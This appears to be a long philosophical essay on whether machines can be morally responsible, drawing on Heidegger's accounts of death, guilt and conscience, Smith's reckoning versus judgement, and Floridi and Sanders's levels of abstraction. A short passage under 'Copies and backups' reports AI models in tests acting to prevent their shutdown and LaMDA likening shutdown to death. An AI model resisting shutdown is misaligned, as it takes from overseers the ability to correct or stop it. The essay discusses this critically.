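Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University of Toronto, distinguished reckoning from judgement in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which he dedicated to Haugeland. A system that reckons manipulates representations that people can interpret as being about the world, but the system doesn't understand what they are about. In *Reckoning and Judgment*, the summary of a lecture on the same theme, Smith describes judgement as deliberative thought "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action".

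drossbucket's *Let’s try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (2022) quotes one of his examples. A user tells a computer to copy a file to the USB stick in slot A, and a trickster swaps the stick just before the copying starts. The computer copies the file to the wrong stick. Smith's complaint is that the computer has no means of distinguishing *that stick* from "whatever is in the slot", so for the computer nothing has gone wrong.

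A person can be fooled in the same way. If someone swaps a traveller's suitcase for one that looks identical, she will take the wrong one home. But she meant her own suitcase all along, and when she finds a stranger's shirts inside, she will realise that this one isn't hers. Smith calls this deferring to the world.

Engineers could make the computer check the stick's serial number. Smith could object that "the stick with this number" is just another description, but the traveller also recognises her suitcase by its scratches and its label. The difference seems to be that she would mind having the wrong suitcase. If so, the example depends on the idea of caring and doesn't explain it. drossbucket similarly complains that throughout the book it is hard to tell when Smith is describing a specific mechanism and when he is leaving room for a future theory.

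Smith also wanted "judgement" to keep its everyday meaning, which is what people lack when they don't consider the consequences of their actions. Philosophy Now's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith* compares it to *phronesis*, the ancient Greek idea of practical wisdom. Maya Krishnan, in a review excerpted by enowning (2020), notes that this adds ethical content that isn't obviously in Heidegger. The addition matters because Heidegger's "care" covers cruel people as well as kind ones. Smith connects judgement to morality by including ethical commitment in its definition, not by drawing on Heidegger's account of existence.

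Responsibility requires at most the capacity for judgement, not good judgement. When a man gambles away his mother's savings, people blame him because his judgement was so poor.

Smith (2017) distinguished ethical deliberation, which he thought needs full judgement, from ethical consequence, which doesn't. A system that only reckons can therefore do a great deal of good or harm. He expected that we would probably build only systems of this kind, but he qualified this as "based on anything we currently understand", and his later lecture summary likewise discussed AI "as currently conceived". Melanie Mitchell's *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* quotes him as taking seriously that people will soon have to live with "synthetic intelligent creatures". His fear was that people would rely on reckoning in situations that need judgement. His view that present methods would not produce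 a machine with judgement is much weaker than Haugeland's confident view that no computational machine could take responsibility.

### Perishing, demise and dying

Haugeland and Smith both say that something must be at stake for a thinker. In *Being and Time*, Heidegger explains what this involves in terms of death, using a distinction between perishing, demise and dying.

Perishing is the end of a living thing, such as an oak or a dog. Demise is the event that ends a person's life. Dying, in Heidegger's unusual sense, is the way people live in relation to their own death throughout their lives, rather than an event. He called this *being-toward-death*. A healthy woman of twenty who gives up the cello to study medicine is already dying in this sense, because she is choosing among possibilities that will not stay open forever.

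Heidegger thought people mostly avoid facing their own death. They say that "one dies", as if death happened to people in general and, for the time being, not to them. But nobody can take over another person's death. Someone might die to save a friend, but the friend would still have to die one day.

Heidegger argues, roughly, that our choices count because our time is finite. A woman can't live every life open to her. If she spends years as a surgeon, she can't get those years back to be a cellist. She doesn't know how many years she has, and putting off the decision uses them up too. Nobody else can live her life for her, so what she does with her time determines who she will have been. If she had endless time, she could follow every choice with its alternative, and it is hard to see how any choice could determine who she was.

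Epoché Magazine's *Heidegger's Bots* (2023) gives a blunter version: "If we get things wrong, we die." Computers, it adds, are wholly indifferent to where their next hour of electricity will come from. Some mistakes do kill the person who makes them, as when a pilot runs out of fuel, but most don't, and many wicked people live to old age. If having something at stake meant that errors are fatal, very little would be at stake in most moral choices. The blunt version also relies on demise, which Heidegger carefully distinguished from dying.

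Haugeland interpreted death in almost the opposite way. According to Lemelin, Haugeland thought that the death in being-toward-death is the breakdown of the norms and practices that made sense of someone's life, rather than biological or social death. He asked who a scientist is, professionally, if her speciality dies. A samurai in the 1870s faced something similar when the Japanese government abolished his class. Even if he was in perfect health, living as a samurai was no longer possible. Other readers think Heidegger tied dying more closely to mortality.

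### Copies and backups

A language model is essentially a very large file of numbers. Its developers can copy the file, run thousands of copies at once, and restore an earlier version if a new one behaves badly. Deleting one copy does not necessarily end the model. This might suggest that such a system has unlimited second chances, and that none of its choices can count.

But even if a machine can be restored, its choices can be final because of what they do to others. If the air force reloads Sparrow's aircraft from the previous day's backup, the aircraft may have no record of the bombing, but the soldiers will still be dead.

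Engineers can also choose whether to keep a backup, and they could build a robot with a single memory that nobody can copy. It would be very odd if an ordinary robot became a candidate for blame because its backup was destroyed. A Heideggerian can agree, since losing the backup only makes the robot easier to destroy, and the possibility of destruction is not dying in Heidegger's sense. But then keeping a backup can't be what prevents a machine from dying in that sense.

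Copying creates more trouble for "mineness", Heidegger's claim that each person's existence is their own. Suppose developers run a thousand copies of a model and one of them lies to a customer. It isn't obvious whether the copy or the model lied, or whether the other 999 copies are at all responsible. Many current systems have this problem, but a robot that learned from its own experience and had never been copied would not.

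In 2022 Google's chatbot LaMDA told the engineer Blake Lemoine that being turned off "would be exactly like death". Morioka (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence, Robots, and Philosophy*, doubts that LaMDA was afraid of anything. He notes that it also claimed to meditate by sitting quietly every day, although it had no body, and he suspects that it was summarising something a human had written. That is a good reason not to trust what LaMDA said about itself, but it doesn't show what, if anything, the system felt.

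In tests, AI models have sometimes acted to prevent people from shutting them down. A Heideggerian wouldn't count this as being-toward-death, because it is at most an attempt to prevent an event. Almost any goal gives a system a reason to stay switched on, since it can't finish the task otherwise. A mouse runs from an owl without considering how to live its life. But a woman who calmly accepts a terminal diagnosis and spends her last year making peace with her sister is a very clear case of being-toward-death, even though she isn't trying to avoid dying.

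This makes it hard to say what evidence would count. In *questioning computationalism*, an online discussion, one participant predicts that language models will be too "stuck in simulation" to defend themselves very wilfully, and another asks what evidence would change his mind. A Heideggerian should be able to answer a similar question about being-toward-death.

### Reward, metabolism and need

One reply to the claim that nothing matters to machines is that many of them have goals. In reinforcement learning, for example, a system acts and then receives a number called a reward, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. But it is hard to believe that the reward is a sort of pleasure, or that winning matters to a chess system trained this way, because the system would learn to lose just as readily if its programmers put a minus sign in front of the reward.

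This is suggestive, but it doesn't prove much. Evolution gave people a liking for sugar, and a different history might have given them other tastes, but their enjoyment of cake is still their own. A goal can come from outside and still belong to the one who has it, so a critic needs another way to distinguish a system that merely serves a purpose from one that has its own.

Hans Jonas, a former student of Heidegger's, traced the difference between living and nonliving things to metabolism. In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966) he observed that a stone goes on existing without doing anything, whereas an organism has to keep replacing the matter it is made of or it soon ceases to exist. Food is therefore good *for the organism* in a way that petrol isn't good for a car. An engine burns its fuel but doesn't rebuild itself from it, and the car continues to exist when the tank is empty.

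Jonas's account of metabolism gives Heideggerians a more definite reason to treat machines differently from living things. It doesn't give them a reason to limit moral agency to people, because amoebas metabolise too and we don't hold them morally responsible. A candle flame also lasts only as long as it takes in new matter, but it presumably has nothing at stake, so constant renewal is not enough. It may not be necessary either, since Jonas describes only one way a thing's existence can depend on what it does, and engineers might find others.

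Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio, neuroscientists at the University of Southern California, made a proposal of this kind in 2019. They noted that AI researchers tend to define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, without asking *whose* goals they are. They suggested building robots that must regulate their own internal states to keep going, much as an animal regulates its temperature. Soft materials full of sensors would make the robots easier to damage and better at detecting damage. Man and Damasio thought such machines might develop an equivalent of feelings, and wanted to know under what conditions a machine could care about what it does.

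A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger when the battery runs low, but nobody thinks it is hungry. Man and Damasio had in mind a robot whose bodily state would affect how it evaluates everything, as thirst affects how a person sees a desert. Such a robot still might not feel anything. Even if it did, Heideggerians could still say that it had only what an animal has.

Having needs is also very different from having moral concern. An aircraft that cared about its own survival might bomb the surrendering soldiers because one of them could shoot at it later. A machine with needs could become a moral patient without becoming answerable for anything it did.

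An article in Epoché Magazine is more hopeful. It proposes that people improve AI as farmers do livestock, by repeatedly selecting the systems that respond best to human needs, until perhaps computers do give a damn. Developers who select for responsible behaviour may get the behaviour without the caring. However, evolution also selected creatures by how they behaved, and some of their descendants care a great deal.

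### Would an immortal person be responsible?

If responsibility depends on mortality, an immortal person wouldn't be responsible for anything. Suppose a nurse starts her shift by taking a pill that makes her immortal. She notices that a patient's drip has run out but carries on playing cards, and the patient dies. She has plainly done something terrible. She had as much knowledge and control as she did the day before, so becoming immortal doesn't excuse her.

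A Heideggerian might answer that the nurse still thinks like a mortal and that the effects would take centuries to appear. This reply has some merit. Bernard Williams discussed Elina Makropulos, who in a play by Karel Čapek has lived for more than three hundred years and has become bored and cold. In Jorge Luis Borges's story "The Immortal", a man who cannot die falls into a quarry, and the other immortals wait seventy years before throwing him a rope because, with endless time, they see no reason to hurry.

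But he was thirsty for seventy years. The immortals' endless lives may explain why they left him there, but most readers will think they behaved appallingly. If they did, they were responsible for leaving him there.

The argument from finitude also exaggerates what endless time would allow. Choices can be final even for someone who will never die, because occasions pass and other people die. If an immortal woman promises to be at her daughter's wedding and misses it, she can't keep that promise later, however long she lives. If her daughter is mortal, the mother will also eventually run out of chances to apologise.

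Someone could object that a being who had *always* been immortal would never have learned to care about anything. That may be right, but the objection needs evidence that mortality is what teaches people to care, since children learn to keep promises and feel bad about breaking them long before they think much about death.

A Heideggerian has a better answer in Haugeland's interpretation, on which being-toward-death does not require mortality. An immortal nurse could still live to see nursing disappear, and with it the person she had understood herself to be. She would be dying in the relevant sense and could be responsible for the patient. But if an immortal person can be dying in this sense, a machine might be too, even if engineers can copy or restore it. A Heideggerian would have to argue that the machine has no understanding of itself to lose, and Heidegger's account of death gives no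 independent reason to think so.

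## From guilt and conscience to moral responsibility

Even if a Heideggerian could show that no machine will ever be Dasein, it wouldn't follow that no machine can do wrong, because "Dasein" is not a moral term. Roden-Bow connects being Dasein to being able to do wrong through self-awareness. Heidegger makes a different connection, which Roden-Bow doesn't use, in the chapter of *Being and Time* on conscience and guilt (§§54–60).

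### The call of conscience

People usually think of conscience as an inner voice that reproaches them for something they did or warns them against something they are about to do. Kant compared it to a court of justice. Heidegger thought these descriptions miss what is basic about conscience. In his view, people mostly listen to the "they" and fail to hear themselves, and conscience interrupts that listening. He described it as a silent call that contains no information or instructions.

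A solicitor who joined his father's firm at twenty-three might, at fifty, lie awake at three in the morning with the sense that something is wrong, though he has broken no rule and nobody has accused him of anything. He is troubled that this is his life and that he has lived it as people in his position do. On Heidegger's account, this is closer to the basic experience of conscience than remorse over a lie would be.

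Heidegger noticed that nobody plans such a call and it often comes against a person's will, yet it doesn't come from anybody else. He thought people were too hasty in concluding that God is speaking or in looking for a biological explanation. The caller is the solicitor himself, anxious about what he could still be. The call seems foreign to him because, as Mulhall explains in *Guilt and Conscience*, nothing could be more alien to someone absorbed in the "they".

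Staehler (2024), in *Hegel and Heidegger on the Phenomenology of Conscience*, suggests that the voice of conscience consists of other people's ideas, which a person has absorbed as norms and as a habit of demanding reasons from himself. This account is more concrete, but it is hard to reconcile with Heidegger's view that the call passes over everything "they" think. It would also make conscience easier for a machine to have, since a language model absorbs other people's norms and habits of argument from what they write.

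### Guilt before any wrongdoing

Heidegger wrote that people all hear "Guilty!" in conscience, however they experience it. The German word *schuldig* can mean owing somebody money, having caused something or being to blame for it. In the ordinary moral sense, people are guilty when they are the reason another person's life lacks something it should have, as when a careless surgeon leaves a patient lame. To find out what these kinds of guilt presuppose, Heidegger set aside debts, other people and any law or "ought". He was left with *being-guilty*, which he defined as being the basis of a "nullity", something that has a "not" in it.

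The solicitor's life has two such "nots". One is his thrownness, the starting point he didn't choose but has to make something of. The other is that, whatever he makes of it, he does not become the musician or farmer he might have been. Heidegger insisted that this is not a defect that enough progress could remove.

"Guilt" is an odd name for passing up possibilities. Staehler explains that some of them are bound to be good, and perhaps better than the one we took, but a woman who marries one kind man instead of another has wronged nobody.

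In §58, Heidegger claimed that people can wrong each other only because they are already guilty in his sense, which doesn't require having wronged anyone. He held that a person must already be guilty in this sense to run up a debt, whereas we usually suppose that running up the debt makes the person guilty. He called being-guilty "the existential condition for the possibility" of moral good and of moral evil, and concluded that morality can't define it because morality presupposes it.

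He says surprisingly little to defend this. The best reason comes from a commentator, Gelven (1972), who says in *culpa (Schuld)* that we can censure people only because they can fail at their existence, and the failure would be their own. It would make no sense to censure a river for flooding a village, because the river isn't failing at anything.

### Resoluteness

Heidegger called the right response to the call "wanting to have a conscience". He meant being ready for the call, not wanting a clear conscience, and he remarked that a good man would be the least willing to announce "I am good". Someone who lives in this readiness, accepts being-guilty and is prepared for anxiety has what he called *resoluteness*. This is his fullest description of authenticity, or owning one's existence instead of drifting with what people in general do.

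The solicitor may keep his job and his colleagues, since Heidegger says that resoluteness does not cut anyone off from the world or from other people. Resoluteness may even allow him to become the "conscience" of others. But Heidegger won't say what he should resolve to do: "Only the resolution itself can give the answer."

### The argument from guilt

With these ideas, a Heideggerian can argue as follows:

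1. A moral agent must be able to owe people something, such as restraint, help or an explanation, and to fail to give it.
2. Nothing can owe anything unless a requirement can *bind* it. It isn't enough that the requirement affects its behaviour or gives others a standard for measuring it.
3. A requirement can bind only a being that has to take over an existence it didn't choose and answer for what it makes of it. (This is being-guilty.)
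4. A machine has no existence to take over in this sense.
5. So a machine owes nobody anything, and it cannot do wrong.

A kitchen scale that reads fifty grams too high fails to meet a standard, but it doesn't owe its owner an accurate reading. According to this argument, when Sparrow's aircraft bombs the surrendering soldiers, it likewise violates the laws of war but owes the soldiers' families nothing. The people who sent the aircraft may owe them a great deal.

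Roden-Bow doesn't explain why self-awareness should matter to responsibility. A chimpanzee that recognises itself in a mirror is aware of itself in some sense, but nobody holds it morally responsible for stealing food. The argument from guilt explains what the chimpanzee lacks. It also fits Heidegger better, because he held that being-guilty comes before any knowledge of it. The solicitor was guilty in this sense throughout the years when he slept soundly.

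The argument from guilt also undermines Roden-Bow's separate point that an autonomous weapon isn't self-directed because humans supplied its initial algorithms. People don't create their own starting point either, so if that ruled out responsibility, no person could be responsible. Heidegger thought that having to take over a starting point one didn't create is what makes responsibility possible.

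The argument from guilt is therefore stronger than Roden-Bow's, but it improves only the third premise, and the fourth still needs support. A language model didn't choose its training data or its developers, and each answer it gives excludes others, so in a sense both of Heidegger's "nots" apply to it. A Heideggerian will say that the model doesn't have to *live with* any of this. That may be true, but it repeats the claim that nothing matters to machines, and the analysis of guilt gives no new reason to believe that claim.

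### Crowell on answering to reasons

The third premise is controversial even among Heidegger's readers. The American philosopher Robert Pippin objects that Heidegger explains how people act *in accord with* norms but not how they act *in light of* them. A toddler who says "thank you" by reflex is only acting in accord with a norm, whereas an adult who says it because a neighbour went to some trouble is acting in light of one.

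Steven Crowell argues in *Normativity and Phenomenology in Husserl and Heidegger* (2013) that the chapter on conscience fills this gap. A teacher might mark essays on Sunday evenings because that is what teachers do. In anxiety she still notices the pile of essays and the deadline, but they no longer move her. Crowell compares norms in this condition to the code of Hammurabi, a set of Babylonian laws that we can read without feeling bound by them. She then has to ask how any reason could be *her* reason, and not just what counts as a reason for teachers.

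Crowell's answer relies on the German word *Grund*, which means both "ground" and "reason". Suppose a woman runs the family shop because eldest daughters in her family always have. Her upbringing is a ground of what she does in the sense that it explains her behavior. She takes over that ground when she treats it as a possible *reason* for carrying on, which she could accept or refuse, and she is then accountable for her choice. Crowell thinks this also commits her to giving other people reasons.

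He contrasts the basketball player Larry Bird with a wasp. There are reasons for what each does, but the wasp doesn't act in light of them, and neither does Bird when he is absorbed in a game. The difference is that only Bird is capable of anxiety. A Heideggerian could class Sparrow's aircraft with the wasp. The aircraft may have perfect information about the laws of war, but those laws could never have more authority for it than Hammurabi's laws have for us.

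Crowell concedes that this argument "remains largely implicit" in *Being and Time*, and he supports it with an essay Heidegger published in 1929. Heidegger says that anyone who hears the call properly keeps silent and doesn't plead a cause, which fits poorly with Crowell's idea that the call leads to giving reasons. But Heidegger also says that someone who understands the call can be "answerable". Even if Crowell is improving on Heidegger more than interpreting him, his version is more useful to the argument about machines, because it explains how being-guilty relates to responsibility.

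### The charge that resoluteness is empty

According to Crowell, the German philosopher Ernst Tugendhat argued in an essay whose title means "We are not hard-wired" that *Being and Time* has no place for deliberation, reasons or norms. In Tugendhat's view, the "they" has only conventional norms, which a hard-wired creature could follow just as well, whereas genuine norms come with a claim that there are good grounds for them. Resoluteness doesn't help, because it answers the question of who I should be, which Tugendhat thought deliberation could not address. *O fundamento de deliberação moral e a dimensão da normatividade* (Fernandes, 2023) discusses Crowell's position in relation to Tugendhat's essay.

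If Tugendhat is right, the argument from guilt fails, because being-guilty can't be what makes people answerable to reasons if facing up to it means abandoning reasons. Crowell replies that Tugendhat asks the wrong question about the chapter. Reasons have to matter to people before they can deliberate, and Tugendhat himself admitted that it isn't obvious how people become motivated to act on grounds that everyone could accept. Crowell thinks Heidegger was explaining how reasons come to matter, not offering a substitute for deliberation. Crowell grants that *Being and Time* contains no account of *moral* deliberation.

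Jürgen Habermas complained that resoluteness is "decisionism", because it exalts the act of deciding without giving guidance about what to decide. Heidegger's students joked that they were resolved but didn't know on what. Heidegger would have accepted part of this criticism, because he thought a conscience that supplied ready-made rules would take away the possibility of acting.

Habermas's objection is much weaker against the argument from guilt than Tugendhat's. A condition for being able to do right or wrong doesn't have to provide a way to distinguish them. Free will, if people have it, doesn't provide one either. The objection works against the claim that resolute people are good, but the argument about machines doesn't depend on that claim.

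### Levinas and the other person

Emmanuel Levinas, who attended Heidegger's lectures in the late 1920s, argued in *Totality and Infinity* (1961) that responsibility begins with the other person, whose face makes a demand on me before I have settled anything about my own existence. If a stranger collapses on a station platform, I owe her help because she needs it, and whether I have faced up to my own existence seems irrelevant.

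Heidegger is open to this objection because he deliberately removed other people from his definition of guilt. He does say that anyone who acts has already become guilty towards others, but other people remain secondary in his account.

A Heideggerian can reply that the stranger's need explains *what* I owe her, while being-guilty explains why I, unlike the bench she fell against, can owe her anything. This is fair, but it doesn't show that being-guilty is the right explanation, and Levinas offered a different one. He remarked that Dasein in Heidegger is never hungry, and in later work he described responsibility as giving away the bread from one's own mouth. His account might exclude a machine that needs nothing, but it wouldn't rely on Heidegger's account of guilt to do so.

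### Heidegger's politics

Heidegger joined the Nazi party in 1933, when he was rector of the University of Freiburg, and remained a member until 1945. Roden-Bow notes that Heidegger never apologised in his work for supporting the regime. The French philosopher Emmanuel Faye has argued for removing Heidegger's books from the philosophical canon. Roden-Bow replies that they can still be useful despite his moral and political failings. This is a sufficient reply to an attack on Heidegger's character, since a person's moral failings don't make his arguments wrong.

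Critics also object to the philosophy itself, as Tanzer (2001) explains in *Heidegger on Freedom and Practical Judgment*. They take the call to authenticity to be Heidegger's version of the command to be moral. On this reading, people obey it by being resolute, but resoluteness has no definite content, so nothing in the theory would help anyone recognise that Nazism was evil. Heidegger himself connected his philosophy with his politics, according to Karl Löwith, a former student who had left Germany because of the Nazis. Löwith reported that Heidegger told him in 1936 that his concept of historicity, the way people take up possibilities from a shared past, was the basis of his political engagement.

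Tanzer argues that the objection misinterprets Heidegger. At least the objection's first step is doubtful. Staehler points out that Heidegger said his distinction between authenticity and inauthenticity was not moralising. If so, the call of conscience isn't a command to be moral, and a resolute person may be a terrible person.

This defense preserves the argument from guilt, though it doesn't make Heidegger seem a better guide to life. Being-guilty is supposed to make both good and evil possible, and any account of moral agency should allow for a resolute Nazi, who is a moral agent even though he does monstrous things. But a Heideggerian who defends the argument this way can't also claim that machines are dangerous because they lack what keeps people decent, since on this account being-guilty doesn't keep people decent.

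### Are inauthentic people responsible?

Suppose a railway clerk in 1942 draws up timetables for deportation trains because everybody in the office is doing their part. He never asks himself what kind of person he is becoming. He is completely absorbed in the "they", yet he is plainly responsible for what he does. Authenticity therefore can't be a condition of moral responsibility.

Heidegger is not entirely clear about this. He writes that wanting to have a conscience is the most basic presupposition for coming to owe something, and that "only so" can Dasein be answerable. Taken literally, this means that the clerk owes nothing until he faces up to his existence, and that the more thoughtless people are, the better their excuse. Responsibility would also come and go. Staehler thinks authenticity is momentary at best, and Heidegger himself says that someone who is resolute now may soon be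 irresolute again.

The rest of the chapter offers a solution. Being-guilty belongs to everyone who exists as Dasein, including people who hide from it, and authenticity is only a way of owning up to it. Heidegger also grants that people who understand conscience in the ordinary way can take it just as seriously. The condition of responsibility should therefore be being-guilty, or perhaps the capacity for authenticity. Crowell's contrast between Bird and the wasp also depends on what each is capable of, since Bird needn't be in crisis during a game.

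A Heideggerian who accepts this correction can't argue that a language model isn't responsible just because it repeats the sort of thing people say, as a mouthpiece of the "they". The clerk also did only the sort of thing people around him did, and he was still responsible. To exempt the model, one has to show that it *couldn't* own what it says, and its everyday output doesn't show that.

### A condition of human morality

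In §58 Heidegger calls being-guilty the condition for *Dasein's* ability to owe anything. Even if he is right, this may only explain how beings like us come to be responsible. Other kinds of beings might become responsible in a different way, just as birds sing without the vocal cords that people need.

The first "not" is that nobody lays their own ground. But if a being had somehow chosen everything about itself, including its character, and then broke a promise, it would be very strange to excuse it for having too much control over its existence. If anything, it would be more responsible than we are. So it is hard to believe that every moral agent must have a beginning it didn't choose.

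There is a similar doubt about whether acting in light of reasons requires anxiety. We can imagine an angel for whom reasons have never lost their force the way they did for the teacher. It understands why promises matter, weighs them against other things and can explain its decisions, but one day it breaks a promise out of spite. Crowell might say that the angel only follows its nature, like the wasp. But unlike the wasp, the angel can consider whether it has a good reason for what it does. So it seems to act in light of reasons even though they have never lost their force for it.

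If we take away what seems peculiar to human life, being-guilty reduces to the ability to treat a reason as a reason and answer for acting on it. Every moral agent plausibly needs this ability. But it is close to the responsiveness to reasons that Fischer and Ravizza require, and it isn't obvious that machines couldn't have it.

The Heideggerian therefore faces a dilemma. If being-guilty includes the whole human structure, with its unchosen beginning and its anxiety, machines may well lack it, but we have no good reason to think that all moral agents must have it. If it includes only answerability to reasons, all moral agents must have it, but we have no good reason to think that machines never could. To avoid the dilemma, the Heideggerian would have to show that nothing can be answerable to reasons without the whole human structure. Crowell's account shows, at most, how the two go together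 in people.

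## Accounts of moral agency that a machine could satisfy

Several philosophers hold that moral agency depends on what a being does or how it is organised, not on how it exists, so a machine might qualify. But they don't all mean the same thing by "moral agent", and only some of their accounts contradict the Heideggerian conclusion.

### Levels of description

The best known of these accounts is Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders's *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). It starts from the fact that people describe the same thing differently depending on what they want to know. A collector asks who has owned a car, a mechanic looks at the engine, and an economist works out what the car costs to run. Floridi and Sanders call each such description a "level of abstraction", which they define as a finite set of *observables*, or variables that each stand for a stated feature of the thing.

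At a given level, something is an agent if it meets three conditions:

- Interactivity: the thing and its surroundings can act on each other.
- Autonomy: it can change its state without directly responding to anything outside it.
- Adaptability: its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state, so that it seems to learn from experience.

They show how much the level matters with Menace, a machine for playing noughts and crosses that Donald Michie built out of matchboxes. Each of about 300 boxes stands for a position in the game and contains coloured beads for the possible moves. The operator picks a bead at random to choose Menace's move. If Menace loses, the operator removes the beads it played, and if it wins, the operator adds more of the same colours. After enough games, Menace stops losing.

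An observer can see Menace learn over a whole tournament, though not in a single game, and at the level of the tournament Menace is an agent. An observer who can also see inside the boxes sees that Menace follows the same fixed procedure throughout, and at that level it is not an agent.

This seems odd, because it suggests that an email filter could stop being an agent when its makers publish the code. Floridi and Sanders reply that whether something is an agent always depends on the level of abstraction, but that some levels suit a given purpose better than others. For ethics, they want a level at which human beings count as agents. This is reasonable, since a neuroscientist who could observe every change in a person's brain might also find that the person's learning follows fixed rules. Finding out how a machine works therefore doesn't show that it isn't an agent.

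### Good and evil as a threshold

Floridi and Sanders then define a moral agent as one capable of actions that can cause moral good or evil. They imagine watching two agents in a hospital, one of which kills a patient while the other cures one. One agent is human and the other is artificial, but nothing at the chosen level of description shows which is which. They conclude that both are moral agents. Whether either meant to do good or harm becomes relevant only when someone asks who was responsible.

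They also define when an agent is good or evil. A *threshold function* takes the values of the observables and returns a single value. People agree in advance on the highest value they will accept, called the tolerance. The agent is morally good if all its actions keep the value within the tolerance, and evil if any action pushes the value above it.

For example, suppose a pump gives a hospital patient a strong painkiller and learns how she responds to it. The observables are her pain, *p*, on a scale from 0 to 10, and the number of breaths she takes per minute, *b*. Too much of the drug slows her breathing, and the staff want at least 12 breaths per minute. They choose this function, with a tolerance of 4:

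*f*(*p*, *b*) = *p* + 2 × max(0, 12 − *b*)

At noon her pain is 3 and she is taking 14 breaths per minute, so *f* = 3 and the pump is within the tolerance. The pump then raises the dose. By one o'clock her pain has fallen to 1, but she is taking only 10 breaths per minute, so *f* = 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, which is above the tolerance. The pump now counts as evil at this level of description, although the patient may come to no harm. The same pump would have counted as good if the staff had set the tolerance at 6.

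Floridi and Sanders accept that people set the tolerance by making ethical judgements. In the example, the staff also decided how to weigh pain against breathing. The pump doesn't have to understand any of this. A Heideggerian can therefore compare it to the kitchen scale that reads fifty grams too high, because both fall short of a standard that somebody else applies.

### Accountable but not responsible

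Floridi and Sanders call an agent *accountable* for a good or evil if the agent is its source. To be *responsible* as well, the agent needs the right mental states. They don't claim that anyone should blame the pump, and they admit that it would be ridiculous to praise or blame present artificial agents.

They give examples of accountability without responsibility. A search-and-rescue dog may save a life, though for the dog the search is only a game. Parents tell small children they have been good or bad before the children can be responsible for anything. Oedipus killed his father and married his mother despite trying hard not to, so he was the source of these evils without being to blame.

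A machine that does harm can be censured, in a sense. Its operators can monitor and modify it, disconnect it from other systems, or delete it without keeping a backup. Floridi and Sanders compare these measures to what antivirus software does with an infected file.

One objection is that Floridi and Sanders mean something different by "moral agent" than the Heideggerians do. People usually call someone accountable when they can demand an explanation from them, but nobody can demand one from the pump. If a moral agent is a being that others can hold responsible, the pump isn't one, and Floridi and Sanders agree that it isn't responsible.

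Floridi and Sanders rightly reply that moral evaluation isn't only about responsibility. An engineer can say that a pump is dangerous and ought to work differently without blaming it, and it is useful to identify the source of a harm before looking for a culprit. But this doesn't show that the source is a moral *agent*. The human immune system interacts with its surroundings, changes without outside prompting and learns from infections. It can also kill someone by overreacting to a peanut. It seems to meet their whole definition, yet hardly anyone would call it a moral agent.

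Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology, calls machines moral *entities* but denies that they could ever be moral agents, as Fabio Tollon explains in the Hungarian Philosophical Review's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Unlike a hammer, which contains no instructions for any particular task, a search engine has its designers' intentions built into it, so its workings matter morally. But the reasons for what it does come from those designers. With Merel Noorman, Johnson also describes machines that act on someone's behalf, such as a program that buys shares as a stockbroker once did. Floridi and Sanders could accept most of this description, and they disagree with Johnson mainly about whether a source of good and harm deserves to be called a moral agent.

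The choice of words may still have practical effects. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses Floridi and Sanders's own levels of abstraction to show differences between people and computers, and examines whether a program that rewrites itself could ever free its designer from responsibility. Floridi and Sanders's definition doesn't imply that it could. Calling the pump accountable doesn't excuse the people who made it, because the pump can be the source of a harm that is also their fault.

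### What companies show

Companies pose a more serious challenge to the Heideggerian conclusion. When a chemical firm dumps untreated waste into a river, people blame the firm itself. They don't suppose that it has feelings, and it doesn't face its own death in Heidegger's sense. If people are right to hold it responsible, it is hard to see why a machine could never be responsible. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) tentatively argues that a machine could be responsible under certain conditions.

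Christian List begins by arguing that some groups really are agents. An intentional agent has beliefs about how things are and goals for how it would like them to be, and it can act on its goals in the light of its beliefs. For example, a woman who wants tea and thinks there is some in the kitchen goes to get it. Economists explain the behaviour of firms in the same way, and List thinks they couldn't explain it otherwise. He argues that if we need to describe something as an agent to explain what it does, we have a provisional reason to believe it is one. A crowd of pedestrians isn't an agent by this test, because calling it one doesn't help explain what it does.

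A firm's beliefs depend on what its directors think, but they can differ from what most of the directors believe. Suppose three directors vote on whether the waste is toxic and then on whether it will reach the river. Amira thinks it is toxic and will reach the river. Ben thinks it is toxic but will stay where it is. Carla thinks it will reach the river but is harmless. The firm accepts both claims by two votes to one, so its official view is that toxic waste will reach the river, although only Amira believes this.

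Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, sets out the comparison with machines in more detail before rejecting it:

1. Someone is responsible for an action if they control it, aim at it and know what harm it will do.
2. A suitably organised company can meet these conditions. Its committees choose between options, its plans set goals and its policies define harms.
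3. A machine could have parts that do the same work, by ranking options, storing goals and recognising harms.
4. So if the company can be responsible, the machine can be too.

The argument only requires machines to resemble companies in the ways that make companies responsible, so a Heideggerian can't answer it just by listing more differences between machines and people. The Heideggerian has to either deny that companies are responsible or find something relevant that companies have and machines lack.

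### The people inside

According to Courtenage, the philosopher Stephanie Collins thinks responsibility requires being aware that one will be doing wrong. A company can meet this condition because its members can have that awareness, but a machine has no members.

Courtenage relies instead on an argument about control. Suppose a hypnotist secretly changes what a man believes and wants, so that he can't conceive of doing anything except harming his neighbour. The man does what he wants, but we wouldn't hold him responsible, because the hypnotist gave him those wants. Courtenage thinks designers control a machine in a similar way. For example, the designers of a program that picks employees for promotion choose the criteria it applies. A company's founders also give it a purpose, but Courtenage argues that the company keeps enough control to be responsible because its choices depend on those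 of its human members.

This is a good reason not to blame the promotion program, but it doesn't obviously extend to every machine. Parents also shape what their children want, usually on purpose, and the children still grow up to be responsible. Courtenage accepts that a machine designed loosely enough might be free enough to be responsible. A machine's freedom therefore depends on its design, so his argument doesn't show that machines can never be responsible.

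It helps to imagine a company that gradually replaces its people. Software takes over the accounts, then the purchasing, and finally the seats on the board. The structure stays the same throughout, and the company continues to make pumps and pollute the river. The agenda of the University of Oxford's *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025), a conference, includes a talk on whether a group made up of both people and AI systems could be blameworthy. If the structure were all that mattered, the company would be just as blameworthy after the last person left. I doubt

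 that many people would still resent the company itself by then. They would be more likely to blame whoever set it up or was still making money from it.

This suggests that a company's responsibility comes at least partly from its people, as a Heideggerian would expect. The evidence isn't conclusive, because people may just be unused to such companies. Even so, it makes ordinary companies weak evidence that something with no people in it could be responsible.

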